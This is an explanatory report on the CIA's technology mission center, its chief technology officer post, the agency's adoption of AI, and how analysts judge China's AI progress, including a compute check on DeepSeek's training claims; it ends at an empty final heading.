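# The CIA's Transnational and Technology Mission Center and intelligence on emerging technology

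## The center from its creation in 2021 to its closure in 2025

The Transnational and Technology Mission Center was a unit of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). William Burns, the agency's director under President Biden, announced it in October 2021. John Ratcliffe, who became director under President Trump in January 2025, closed it in October 2025. The center tracked other countries' current and near-term capabilities in fields such as artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips, quantum computing and biotechnology. It was also responsible for economic security, climate change and global health. Nearly all of its output is secret, and outsiders know about it from official statements, a few interviews and some press reports.

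### Directorates and mission centers

The CIA has two kinds of large unit, and an officer can belong to one of each at the same time. The first kind is the directorate, a career branch that hires, trains and manages officers in one discipline. There are five directorates. As the CIA described them before a recent renaming, Operations collects intelligence from human sources and carries out covert action, Analysis writes assessments for the president and other policymakers, Science and Technology develops technical means of collection, Digital Innovation handles cyber work and computing, and Support keeps the other four running.

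The second kind is the mission center, which brings officers from all five directorates together to work on one region or issue. The CIA's *Ask Molly* (2024), a question-and-answer column on the agency's website, compares the directorates to the branches of the armed forces and the mission centers to the combatant commands. The Army recruits and trains a soldier, but a combatant command directs the operation in which the soldier serves. Similarly, the Directorate of Analysis would train and promote an analyst who studies foreign chip factories, but the analyst might work in a mission center beside an operations officer looking for sources in those factories.

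When Director John Brennan introduced the mission centers in 2015, an administration official told CNN (2015) that they were partly modeled on the military commands, because one commander answers for everything in a region. In *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce*, Brennan (2015) put an assistant director in charge of each center and tied none of them to a single directorate. The CIA (2015) opened the first ten that October, six for regions and four for issues, including a Mission Center for Global Issues.

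### The reviews of 2021 and the announcement

In *Statement for the Record*, a written statement to the Senate before his confirmation, Burns (2021), a career diplomat, named four priorities: China, technology, people and partnerships. He regarded technology as the main area of competition with China. In April 2021, he told Congress that nearly a third of the CIA's workforce already worked primarily on technology and cyber matters, the broadcaster VOA reported. The later reorganization gave part of this existing work its own center and chief.

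Burns began reviewing each priority when he took office in March. In July he told NPR that he did not want to repeat an overhaul on the scale of Brennan's six years earlier, and that "smart adjustments" to a solid framework were enough. The questions he described were mostly about China: how to organize headquarters for a rivalry that also involves officers working on Africa, and whether to station China specialists around the world, as the agency had once done with Soviet specialists. His comments on technology focused on how the cameras and sensors of "smart cities" make it hard for an officer to meet a source unseen.

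Burns announced the results on October 7, 2021. In its statement, the CIA (2021) listed two new mission centers, one for China and one for transnational and technology issues. It also listed a new post of chief technology officer, a program to bring in outside experts for one or two years, and faster hiring. David Cohen, the deputy director, was to oversee the changes.

The same reorganization eliminated the separate mission centers for Korea and Iran that Mike Pompeo, Trump's first CIA director, had set up in 2017. Burns moved Korea back into the East Asia and Pacific center and Iran back into the Near East center, which left China as the only country with its own center. In *CIA will focus on China with new mission center*, CNN's Marquardt quoted a senior CIA official who called Korea and Iran regional matters and China a global one. Another official told VOA that work on Korea and Iran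 would not lose resources. Rodney Faraon, a former CIA analyst of China, told Marquardt that the mergers were probably a matter of resources and bureaucratic convenience, but that giving China and technology their own mission centers signaled that they had become more important.

China received most of the attention. *CIA creates working group on China as threats keep rising* (Merchant, 2021) reported weekly director-level meetings to drive the agency's China strategy, and nobody announced anything comparable for technology. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the agency, was unusual in focusing on technology. In CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology*, he called it the bigger area for growth of the two, partly because the agency "has a long way to go."

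### The mandate

The center's official mandate was to work on global problems that affect U.S. competitiveness. The CIA statement gave emerging technologies, economic security, climate change and global health as examples, and a senior official quoted in the Inquirer's *CIA creating high-level unit to focus on China* (2021) added humanitarian disasters.

*Emerging technologies.* This is the part with the fullest public account, thanks to Sheetal Patel, the center's first head. In an interview on the podcast Tech’ed Up, in about the fall of 2023, Patel said that the center had asked people inside and outside the intelligence agencies which technologies would shape global competition and also had both civilian and military uses. It settled on six areas:

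- next-generation communications, meaning 5G and then 6G mobile networks
- advanced computing, including quantum computing and quantum sensing
- biotechnology
- financial technology, such as digital currencies
- advanced power, chiefly batteries
- microelectronics

AI was deliberately left off the list. Patel explained that it applies to all six and would change how fast each advances. The center also looked at how adversaries might use AI, for instance to spread disinformation or to tighten an authoritarian government's control over its population.

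The aim was to avoid technical surprise, a foreign advance that the government fails to foresee in time to respond. The example discussed in the interview was Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. American network operators had installed its hardware, then had to remove it at great cost after officials decided it could be used for surveillance. Patel wanted policymakers to be warned before such equipment was installed.

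*Economic security.* Patel recalled in *Expert Q&A* after retiring that the center had economists and energy specialists who followed supply chains and the oil and energy markets. Its questions included what would happen to the dollar's role if China's central bank issued a digital currency and other countries traded in it, and whether investigators could still trace terrorist financing that moved through cryptocurrencies. Other questions were about geography. A foreign company may build a port for military or commercial reasons, but Patel told Tech’ed Up that one should also check whether there is a mine nearby.

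*Climate change and global health.* Almost nothing is public about the center's work on these subjects. Burns had told the Senate that both were taking a heavy toll on Americans, and the CIA included both in the center's mandate. Patel barely discussed either subject in the two interviews, and the CIA has not described any product, program or staff that the center devoted to them. They may have been a small part of the center's work, or nobody may have asked about them in public.

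The technology center probably covered such different subjects because it inherited climate and health from Global Issues, one of the ten mission centers of 2015. The list of December 2024 has the other nine, plus China and the technology center, but not Global Issues. Climate and health are subjects that a center for global issues would have covered. The CIA has not confirmed this explanation.

No public document defines how the center divided its work with the China Mission Center. On paper, the China center covered every subject concerning China and the technology center covered its own subjects in every country, so Chinese chips, batteries and AI fell under both. Those were the cases that mattered most. The senior official who spoke to Marquardt acknowledged that the two centers "naturally overlap." Patel's description of daily practice suggests that there may not have been a fixed division.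 She described a "best athlete model," in which whichever center or directorate could do a job best would do it, with the technology center pulling the expertise together.

The two centers were probably far apart in size. In a January 2025 interview carried by KALW (2025), Burns said that the CIA had tripled its spending on China, to about 20 percent of the agency's budget. That figure covers work on China across the agency, not just in its China center. Burns gave no figure for technology, and the technology center's budget and headcount have never become public.

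### Studying foreign technology and using technology

Emerging-technology intelligence gives policymakers a judgment about what a rival can do with a new technology, while technology adoption gives an intelligence service's own officers a working tool. The CIA's *Technology at the Agency*, addressed to potential suppliers, is about adoption: the agency wants to be an early adopter of technologies it does not invent. Burns had asked for both intelligence and adoption in 2021, as had Morell.

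Accounts of the technology center's purpose differ. CBS News, summarizing the announcement, wrote that it would focus on foreign technological development. But the best-known report of its closure, The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*, from the spring of 2026, described a center that looked for new technologies the agency could use to gather intelligence. If the center looked for tools, Ratcliffe merged it with other groups doing the same work, but if it studied foreign technology, he closed the only mission center whose name reflected that job.

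The evidence favors the second reading. The 2021 mandate lists emerging technologies alongside economic security, climate and health, which are subjects an agency can study but not buy. Patel, who ran the center for about three years, said its questions were what a technology's whole "ecosystem" looks like, how the technology affects national security, and how to prevent a technical surprise. The most telling evidence is that, when asked about AI, she told Tech’ed Up that another unit, an Office of Artificial Intelligence in the Directorate of Digital Innovation, was working out how to bring it "into the building." The only contrary evidence is an unsourced background clause in an article about a different unit.

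Still, the clause in The Record probably had some basis. The center's job included building relationships with technology companies because, as Patel repeatedly said, the innovation was happening there and not in government. The center wanted to learn from them where a technology was heading, who was working on it and where the parts came from. Such conversations can easily turn to what the company sells, and Patel also said that the center did "everything from collection to analysis to technology." The center very likely did some scouting for useful tools, but this appears to have been a sideline.

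### Sheetal Patel

Officials would not say who would lead the center when Burns announced it. The CIA appointed Patel in January 2022, according to *Sheetal Patel*, a biography from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a professional association. She was an intelligence officer rather than a technologist. She had studied history and security policy, joined the agency as a military analyst covering South Asia, and served in the region as deputy chief of station, the second-ranking CIA officer at a post abroad. In 2003 and 2004 she handled Afghanistan on the National Security Council staff, and she also worked as executive assistant to two CIA directors. Since 2019 she had been assistant director for counterintelligence, which protects the agency's people and secrets from foreign spies.

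Patel's background fits the view that the center was an intelligence unit. She called herself an all-source analyst, someone who combines reports from human sources, technical collection and public material into one assessment. An engineer would have been a more natural choice to lead a center meant chiefly to find and buy tools. By contrast, the agency recruited its new chief technology officer from the private sector.

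Patel retired early in 2025 after 28 years. The Cipher Brief's *Inside CIA's Mission to Maximize Technology* (2025), an interview released on April 30, already treats her as a former official. She has since become a consultant and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Sheetal Patel*, an adviser to a law firm and a venture capital fund. The center lasted roughly another half year or more, possibly under an acting head, but no successor's name appears in the public record.

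In the interview, Patel said she expected "some evolutions to the mission center and some changes," and did not object to them as long as the agency stayed focused on emerging technologies. She did not hint that the center might close.

### The closure

Ratcliffe closed the center in an internal reorganization that The Record dates to October 2025. Other offices "performing similar work" took over its functions. In the same reorganization, he made the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the agency's hacking unit, a mission center. The CIA informed Congress but made no public announcement, which The Record suggested might be because of the long government shutdown that fall. The shutdown could explain a delay of weeks, but the closure became public only the following spring, in one paragraph of a story about the hacking unit.

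The agency has stayed quiet since. The CIA's biography of Ratcliffe names organizations he created but none he closed. In a June 2026 speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) ranked emerging technologies alongside China as the agency's top priority and described his changes to its structure at some length, but did not mention the technology center.

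The center is missing from the CIA's *Organization*, the official guide to the agency's structure, which as of November 2026 lists eleven mission centers, the same number as in December 2024. Eight have been there since 2015: Africa, Counterintelligence, Counterterrorism, East Asia and Pacific, Europe and Eurasia, Near East, South and Central Asia, and Weapons and Counterproliferation. The rest have changed as follows.

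| Subject | October 2015 | December 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global issues and technology | Global Issues | Transnational and Technology | no center |
| China | no center | China | China |
| The Americas | Western Hemisphere | Western Hemisphere | Americas and Counternarcotics |
| Cyber | no center | no center | Center for Cyber Intelligence |

The CIA has not identified any of the offices that received the center's work. The China Mission Center is an obvious candidate for the work on China, and the Directorate of Analysis could have taken back analysts of other countries' technology, but both are guesses. There is slightly more evidence about the center's dealings with companies, which may have moved to a new Office of Corporate Partnerships. Ratcliffe told the same audience in June that he had set up this office as a single point of access for private industry. However,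 he presented it as a remedy for poorly coordinated outreach and did not say whether anyone from the technology center had moved there. It is not known whether the agency still assigns officers to climate change and global health or, if it does, which offices took over those subjects.

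## The chief technology officer and the agency's own use of technology

Burns announced the post of chief technology officer (CTO) together with the technology center, but the CTO's main job was to improve the CIA's own technology.

### Why Burns created the post

Soon after taking office, Burns asked Dawn Meyerriecks, who had led the Directorate of Science and Technology from 2014 to 2021, to review the agency's work on technology. Meyerriecks said that the CIA had long believed it could do everything itself, according to *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. She saw no reason it could not adapt commercial products.

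The agency already had some links to the industry. About 25 years earlier, it had helped found In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture capital fund whose successful investments include the data company Palantir. But the CIA also wanted offers from established firms and from start-ups with other backers, and those companies found it confusing to deal with. Its needs were secret, so they could not tell what to sell it, and its contracts required many layers of approval.

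Burns tried other ways to bring in outside knowledge. The outside experts mentioned in the CIA's October 2021 announcement were to come through a Technology Fellows program. The CIA does not appear to have published how many fellows came or whether the program still exists. The description of a podcast episode on Global Player from that month also mentions a corporate board devoted to technology, but it is unclear whether company executives sat on it or it was an internal committee.

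### What the CTO could do

On April 29, 2022, the CIA (2022) named Nand Mulchandani, a Silicon Valley executive, as its first CTO. His job was to make sure the agency was using the latest innovations and to look for the next ones. Mulchandani said in the same notice that he would help build "a comprehensive technology strategy."

The Directorate of Science and Technology and the Directorate of Digital Innovation already handled the agency's technology, and the CTO did not replace the head of either. In a March 2023 episode of the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*, Mulchandani described his office as an "all Agency" function that brought together people from different directorates and mission centers.

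His work overlapped with the technology center's because both tracked emerging technologies. In Stanford GSB's *Nand Mulchandani* (2024), an alumni interview, he said that part of the job was "learning and mastering six to ten emerging tech markets." His examples cover all six areas that Patel's center had chosen, and add AI, space and fusion. Their purposes presumably differed, since the center had to warn policymakers and the CTO had to find technology the agency could use. Still, both needed to talk to the same companies, and the CIA has not explained how they divided those contacts.

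It is also unclear whether the CTO could tell other offices what to do. Metis Strategy's *The CIA's CTO Nand Mulchandani on AI, National Security* (2024) calls him Burns's "principal technology advisor," but other accounts suggest a larger role. Mulchandani told Stanford GSB that he managed a broad portfolio of technology and that the agency had made the post part of its senior leadership team. The Hoover Institution, where he later became a visiting fellow, says he was charged with modernizing the agency's technological foundations. None of these accounts mentions a budget or power to approve or block another office's purchases. Much of the work he described publicly was persuasion, such as writing a strategy, meeting companies and inviting speakers. He was probably an influential adviser who also oversaw some projects, but the CIA has not published the terms of the post.

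### Mulchandani's three years

Mulchandani had co-founded three software companies and run a fourth, and larger firms bought all four. He then went back to university, partly to prepare to run for Congress, but the seat he wanted never opened up. Through a classmate he met Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who was setting up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Mulchandani became the center's CTO and later its acting director. He told the CIA's podcast that Burns offered him the CIA job by phone about ten minutes after they first met, while Mulchandani was still in the agency's parking lot. He started on June 21, 2022.

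On the podcast, Mulchandani said start-ups and spy agencies differ mostly in scale. A spy agency traditionally runs small, targeted operations that leave few traces, while a Silicon Valley company wants as many users as possible, and nearly all modern technology depends on that kind of growth. These approaches can conflict. If thousands of officers carried the same custom device, for example, a foreign service that identified one officer's device could look for the others. He wanted to combine the two approaches without losing what made the agency effective, which he called "a huge challenge."

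He began with his own office. The CIA had given him a space near its top leaders that, by his account, contained about 400 small rooms full of safes and paper. He had most of the walls removed and held meetings in the open, which he admitted "freaks some people out."

Mulchandani was fairly cautious about generative AI. In *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, an Associated Press interview, Bajak (2024) asked him about his remark that one should treat such a system like a "crazy, drunk friend." Mulchandani explained that a model's made-up answers can help in brainstorming by pushing a person toward an unusual idea, but he would not yet use a model for precise math or to design an airplane. He was judging the models of early 2024, and the part about math is now out of date.

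The CIA used AI mainly to summarize foreign media, because no analyst could read everything the agency collects. Analysts still had to explain which data they relied on and how they reached their conclusions. Mulchandani said the agency was not asking machines to judge how far to trust a human source. He saw little cultural resistance to AI among the staff. The harder problem was that the CIA keeps many data sets separate, often for legal rather than security reasons, and an AI system is more useful when it can search them together.

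It is hard to say how much Mulchandani changed. The CIA said in March 2023 that he had completed the technology strategy, but no public version seems to exist. Two AI tools came into use during his time. Osiris, a chatbot that draws on public and commercially available material, had thousands of users across the 18 U.S. intelligence agencies by May 2024, and Bajak lists it among the projects Mulchandani oversaw. The other tool lets analysts question simulated versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Mulchandani praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed it, but it is unclear who built it or how well its answers match what the real leaders do.

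The Star describes his mandate as making it easier for companies to sell to the CIA, but he made less progress on contracts. In January 2025 he unrolled a six-foot chart of the steps needed to get one. Gallina, then head of Digital Innovation, said the agency had declassified some material so that companies could see what problems it wanted to solve. But the CIA was still reviewing its rules at that point, and Ratcliffe later said that purchases were still taking two to three years.

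### No known successor

Mulchandani left the post on June 21, 2025, exactly three years after he started. FedScoop's *Nand Mulchandani steps down as CTO of the CIA* reported that he would stay on as an adviser, but named no successor.

The CIA has not publicly named a CTO since, nor has it said that it abolished the post. Its leadership page lists only the director, deputy director and executive director, but this is weak evidence that the post is gone because a CTO might not be listed there anyway. Ratcliffe's June 2026 speech is stronger evidence, since he described his changes to the agency's technology offices in some detail and never mentioned a CTO. The post may well have lapsed, though someone could hold it without a public announcement.

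### Ratcliffe's reorganization

Ratcliffe largely agreed with Burns about the problem. At his confirmation hearing he said that the CIA had "struggled to keep pace" as innovation moved to the private sector, and he promised to expand Burns's efforts. His own changes focused on how the agency buys technology and which offices run it.

On February 9, 2026, the CIA (2026) announced a new acquisition framework. Before officers can use a commercial product, the agency has to define what it needs, vet the seller, sign a contract and check that the product is safe to run on its systems. The framework centralized the vetting of sellers and simplified the safety check. It also set out ways to bring in prototypes quickly and use the CIA's special legal authorities for essential purchases. Ratcliffe later said that he was moving decisions down to the lowest possible level. According to FedScoop's *CIA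 restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, the chief procurement officer, Effie Fragogiannis, leads the framework.

FedScoop reported that the Office of Corporate Partnerships, Ratcliffe's single point of contact for companies, had already begun dealing with SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell. But in the prepared text of the speech, Ratcliffe said only that he had personally invited leaders of such companies to the CIA early in his tenure. The CIA's web page for vendors does not mention the new office. It directs companies to a procurement portal or an online form, and the agency promises to reply within 45 days if it is interested.

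Ratcliffe also turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into the Directorate of Mission Systems. The new directorate kept cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure, and began putting the agency's data into standard formats, which could ease the problem of separated data that Mulchandani had described. It gave up offensive hacking, which went to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, and open-source intelligence, which uses publicly or commercially available material. Ratcliffe did not say where the open-source work went, and he did not mention the Office of Artificial Intelligence, which Patel had placed in the old directorate.

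### Is the CIA buying faster?

Ratcliffe said in his speech that, before he took office, buying a new technology "at the enterprise level" took as long as 24 months on average, and a security assessment then took at least nine more. He said the whole process often took three years or longer. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. He reported nearly 400 acquisitions "in just 6 months," which he said would once have taken several years.

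That last claim does not follow from the old delays. Even if every purchase used to take 24 months, the agency could have completed 400 every six months with about 1,600 under way at once. To show that it now buys more, Ratcliffe would need to give a figure for a comparable earlier period, and he did not.

He also did not say how large the purchases were. The 24-month figure covers only enterprise-level technology, presumably systems for use across the agency. The 400 may include anything from a major cloud contract to a few software licenses, and small purchases were probably always quicker.

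The total of 400 purchases is also weak evidence of how long a typical purchase now takes. FedScoop counts them from the framework's launch, less than five months before the speech. If all 400 began and ended under the framework, they were necessarily quick, because slower purchases would still have been unfinished. If some began earlier, they cannot be credited entirely to the framework.

It is also unclear whether the six-month goal includes the security assessment. If a nine-month assessment still follows, the whole process would take 15 months, less than half the old time.

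The latest count is hard to interpret too. Otto (2026), in *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, reported that Ellis, the agency's deputy director, put the total at more than 400 on September 8. At the pace Ratcliffe described, the CIA would have made roughly 150 more purchases in the ten weeks after his speech. The pace may have dropped, or Ellis may have been repeating the earlier figure. He may also have meant that each of the 400 purchases took less than six months.

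The CIA is probably buying faster, since central vetting and fewer approvals should save time, but nobody outside the agency can tell from these numbers how much faster.

### How the CIA uses AI

The Washington Times (2025) reported that by April 2025 the agency had put generative AI tools on its top secret systems. A year later, Ellis said in a speech that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The agency has not made public what counts as a project, what the report was about or how much of it a person rewrote.

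Ellis said that analysts would get AI "coworkers" in the coming years. These would flag trends, edit drafts and check them against the agency's standards, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts." They would also help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, which seems hard to do without doing some of the thinking. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

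The CIA also wants to avoid depending on one supplier. Mulchandani said in 2024 that the agency was using nearly all the leading models because each new release overtook the last. Ellis gave another reason, saying the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. He did not name a company, but earlier in 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out its products.

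## How foreign AI progress is assessed, and what the CIA has said

The CIA does not appear to have published how it judges another country's AI. Officials have described a few parts of the process, and the intelligence agencies jointly publish some of their conclusions each year. Outside analysts and a testing center in the Commerce Department explain their methods more openly. The CIA could use all of those methods, but nobody has documented which it uses.

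### What policymakers want to know

Assessments of foreign AI progress usually estimate how many months China is behind the United States, which gives the government an idea of how long it has to prepare. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the risks of the most advanced American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. For example, if an American model became able to write working cyberattacks in April and China were six months behind, defenders would have until about October to prepare.

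The plan called for the intelligence agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. ("Frontier" means the most advanced at the time.) The agencies were to work with partners including the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

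The administration also asked the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to keep updating their joint assessments of how widely rival militaries and spy services use AI. This is a separate question from model quality, since an army with slightly worse models could still make more use of them. Finally, intelligence officials were to help the Commerce Department find out where smugglers were diverting restricted American chips. None of these passages gives a task to the CIA in particular, and the agencies have apparently published nothing about how they responded.

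### The evidence

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, so a country's supply limits how many such models it can train. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) judged that China could make fairly advanced chips with older equipment but would struggle to make good ones in large numbers. Outside analysts also use satellite pictures of data centers' power and cooling equipment to estimate roughly how many chips a building could run.

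These counts can be far too low or far too high. Trade records miss chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. They also miss smuggled chips, which the House Select Committee on China covers in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). On the other hand, a data center may be half empty, or its owner may use it to serve customers rather than to train models.

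Financial figures indicate how much effort a country or company is making, but not how much progress. The Beijing developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. According to CAISI (2026), investors valued it at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at about $65 billion that July. Its value surely rose much faster than its models improved. Spending is a better measure of effort than market value, but subsidies can hide it. In a joint report of November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China described Chinese developers as running heavy losses with the help of state investment and subsidized computing.

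Research papers explain technical methods, and their lists of contributors help an analyst see who works where and who has left. But a company chooses what to publish, and it may hide its best idea or exaggerate its achievements.

Released models are the best evidence of AI capabilities because other people can run them. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models that are not public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest." American companies hold back models too, which adds to the uncertainty.

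The CIA specializes in human sources, the one kind of evidence here that outside analysts mostly lack. An employee of a Chinese laboratory could reveal a failed training run, a planned model or a secret military project. However, an engineer may know only one team's work or believe the company's own exaggerations, and some sources turn out to be working for the other side. Even an accurate report of a plan does not show that the plan will succeed. In Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, Ellis said, as Burns had, that surveillance technology makes it harder to work with such sources.

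The CIA's documented practice is to combine such evidence, as Patel did when she was an all-source analyst. According to Defense One, the agency's technology reports can cover subjects including semiconductors, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and research. The CIA has not said publicly how its analysts weigh a source's claims against a count of chips.

### An outside check on DeepSeek's claim

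The case of the Chinese company DeepSeek is a good example of what an outside analyst can calculate from a published paper. There is no public evidence that the CIA did this calculation.

DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours. Assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour, DeepSeek put the cost of the entire training at less than $5.6 million, a surprisingly low figure that raised the question of whether it was possible.

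The first step is to estimate the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but it activates only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

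6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Dividing the operations by the roughly 9.6 billion seconds in 2.664 million hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's theoretical peak is about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of the two, so its chips ran at roughly a third of their 16-bit peak, or a sixth of their 8-bit peak. The claim is plausible because these speeds are ordinary for large training runs, which never reach the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from each other.

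The check would catch a large understatement of chip-hours but not a smaller one. If DeepSeek had reported 400,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to run faster than its 8-bit peak, which is impossible. If the company had really used twice as many hours as it reported, its chips would have run at about a sixth of their 16-bit peak, which is slow but possible. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to take the company's word for the hours and the amount of text.

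The calculation also doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek owned or how many of its experiments failed. DeepSeek excluded earlier research and test runs from its $5.6 million cost figure, so the figure covers one successful run but not the cost of building a laboratory that can do it. The calculation also cannot detect distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If DeepSeek trained V3 on an American model's outputs, the American company had already paid for much of the work.

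### Testing the models

CAISI tests models directly by running Chinese and American models on the same sets of problems and comparing the scores over time. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) estimated that this newer DeepSeek model was about eight months behind the frontier. This means, roughly, that the best public American models had reached the same overall level eight months earlier.

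An overall score can hide large differences between subjects, and it depends heavily on which tests are chosen. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks it had picked itself. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, so even Moonshot's own choice of tests did not put K3 ahead of the best American model. An outside index ranked K3 third, behind those two models. K3 did come first in a contest to design attractive web pages, so someone who looked only at web design would have concluded that China was ahead.

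Official estimates have also varied with who made them. The House select committee's spring 2025 report on DeepSeek put the American lead at probably about three months, not the "often-cited 18 months," according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. Later that year, CAISI finished its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind," according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The two assessments did not cover exactly the same models. Still, a committee worried about Chinese technology has reason to stress how close China is, while a department that promotes American AI has reason to stress the American lead. I trust CAISI's numbers more than Lutnick's summary of them.

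Such estimates are becoming harder to compare in public. Hsiao (2026) wrote in June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 contains figures from mid-July, so the order may have exempted Chinese models or taken effect slowly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

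### From evidence to a judgment

An intelligence analyst also has to tell policymakers how likely a conclusion is. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for the CIA and the other intelligence agencies, "probably" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. Confidence is separate and depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might think a Chinese laboratory will probably finish a model this year but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one source.

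These phrases appear in the Annual Threat Assessment, the agencies' main public statement. In March 2025, the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This judgment was easy to support, since the Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The agencies said much less about how good China's models were. They mentioned a boom in generative AI and called Chinese companies world leaders in areas such as image recognition and mass surveillance, but did not name any of those companies or estimate the gap with the United States in months.

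A year later, AI had its own section near the front of the document, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that it was far more prominent than in the two previous years. But the section had less detail about China than the 2025 passage. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the "most capable competitor" and credited its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, but again did not estimate the gap.

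Readers also cannot pick out the CIA's opinion on AI. The National Intelligence Council writes the assessment with all the agencies, so the CIA contributed, but it might have put things differently on its own. The 2025 edition gives the CIA's own view on one scientific question, the origin of COVID-19, but not on AI.

The Pentagon has been a little more specific, judging in its annual report on China that Chinese developers narrowed the performance gap in language models during 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025). It released the report at the end of December 2025, when those models were at least a year old. Public reports like this are useful for checking a trend, but they come out too late to show where China stands now.

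### Distillation and the House report of November 2026

The two House committees went further than the agencies had in public, concluding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models." They wrote that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American systems. The House Select Committee on the CCP had already said in a 2025 report that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation.

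If this is right, it should change forecasts more than assessments of the current threat. A company that depends on copying can stay within a few months of the leaders, but it would have trouble taking the lead, and it might slow down if American companies managed to block the copying. But a copied ability is as dangerous as an original one to someone defending a hospital's computers today.

It is hard to say how much of the progress comes from copying, because the claim that "much" of it does is not quantified. The committees drew on classified briefings and added a classified annex, so they may have better evidence than they could publish. They also consulted American AI developers, who know most about the copying but would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, OpenAI, Google,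 Anthropic and xAI have all reported distillation attacks. These reports make it very likely that the attacks are real, but they do not show how much the attacks helped.

The committees also rejected the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas, above all in cybersecurity. Their main example was Zhipu's newest open-weight model. In September 2026, an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

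Five months is barely less than six, so the example does not show that the gap has closed. The argument is stronger on safety, which an estimate of the gap in months does not measure. Anthropic could restrict who used Mythos Preview, but anyone can download Zhipu's model and, by the committees' estimate, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

### What Ellis has said

Ellis has spoken more specifically about this work in public than any other CIA official since the change of administration. In May 2025, he told Axios that China was the agency's top priority and that the CIA wanted to help American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in areas like AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries. Patel's center had already followed all of these subjects, but the emphasis on helping companies was new.

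In April 2026, about six months after Ratcliffe closed the technology center, Ellis said that the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology. This is the closest thing to a public measure of the work, but it is a poor one because Ellis did not give the starting number. It is also unclear what period he was comparing or whether the agency had changed what it counts as a technology report.

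Even with a baseline, the count would measure activity rather than accuracy. If one source wrongly believed that a Chinese laboratory had 100,000 advanced chips, ten reports from that source would add ten to the count but be no more accurate than one. To measure accuracy, the agency would have to compare its past judgments with what happened. For example, it could compare the date its analysts expected a Chinese model to match a particular American one with the date one did. If the CIA keeps such records for AI, it has not released them.

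Doubling the reports could still be an improvement, especially if the agency had been neglecting important companies. At a conference in September 2026, Ellis said that competition with China requires different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information is in the private sector, outside traditional government and military systems, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. This shift also requires different expertise, and Ellis wanted more officers with technical backgrounds.

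Targeting companies makes sense for AI because their engineers know whether the latest training run worked, which a ministry familiar with their subsidies may not know. Ellis did not say which companies the CIA was targeting or whether it had recruited anyone inside them.

### Did DeepSeek surprise the agencies?

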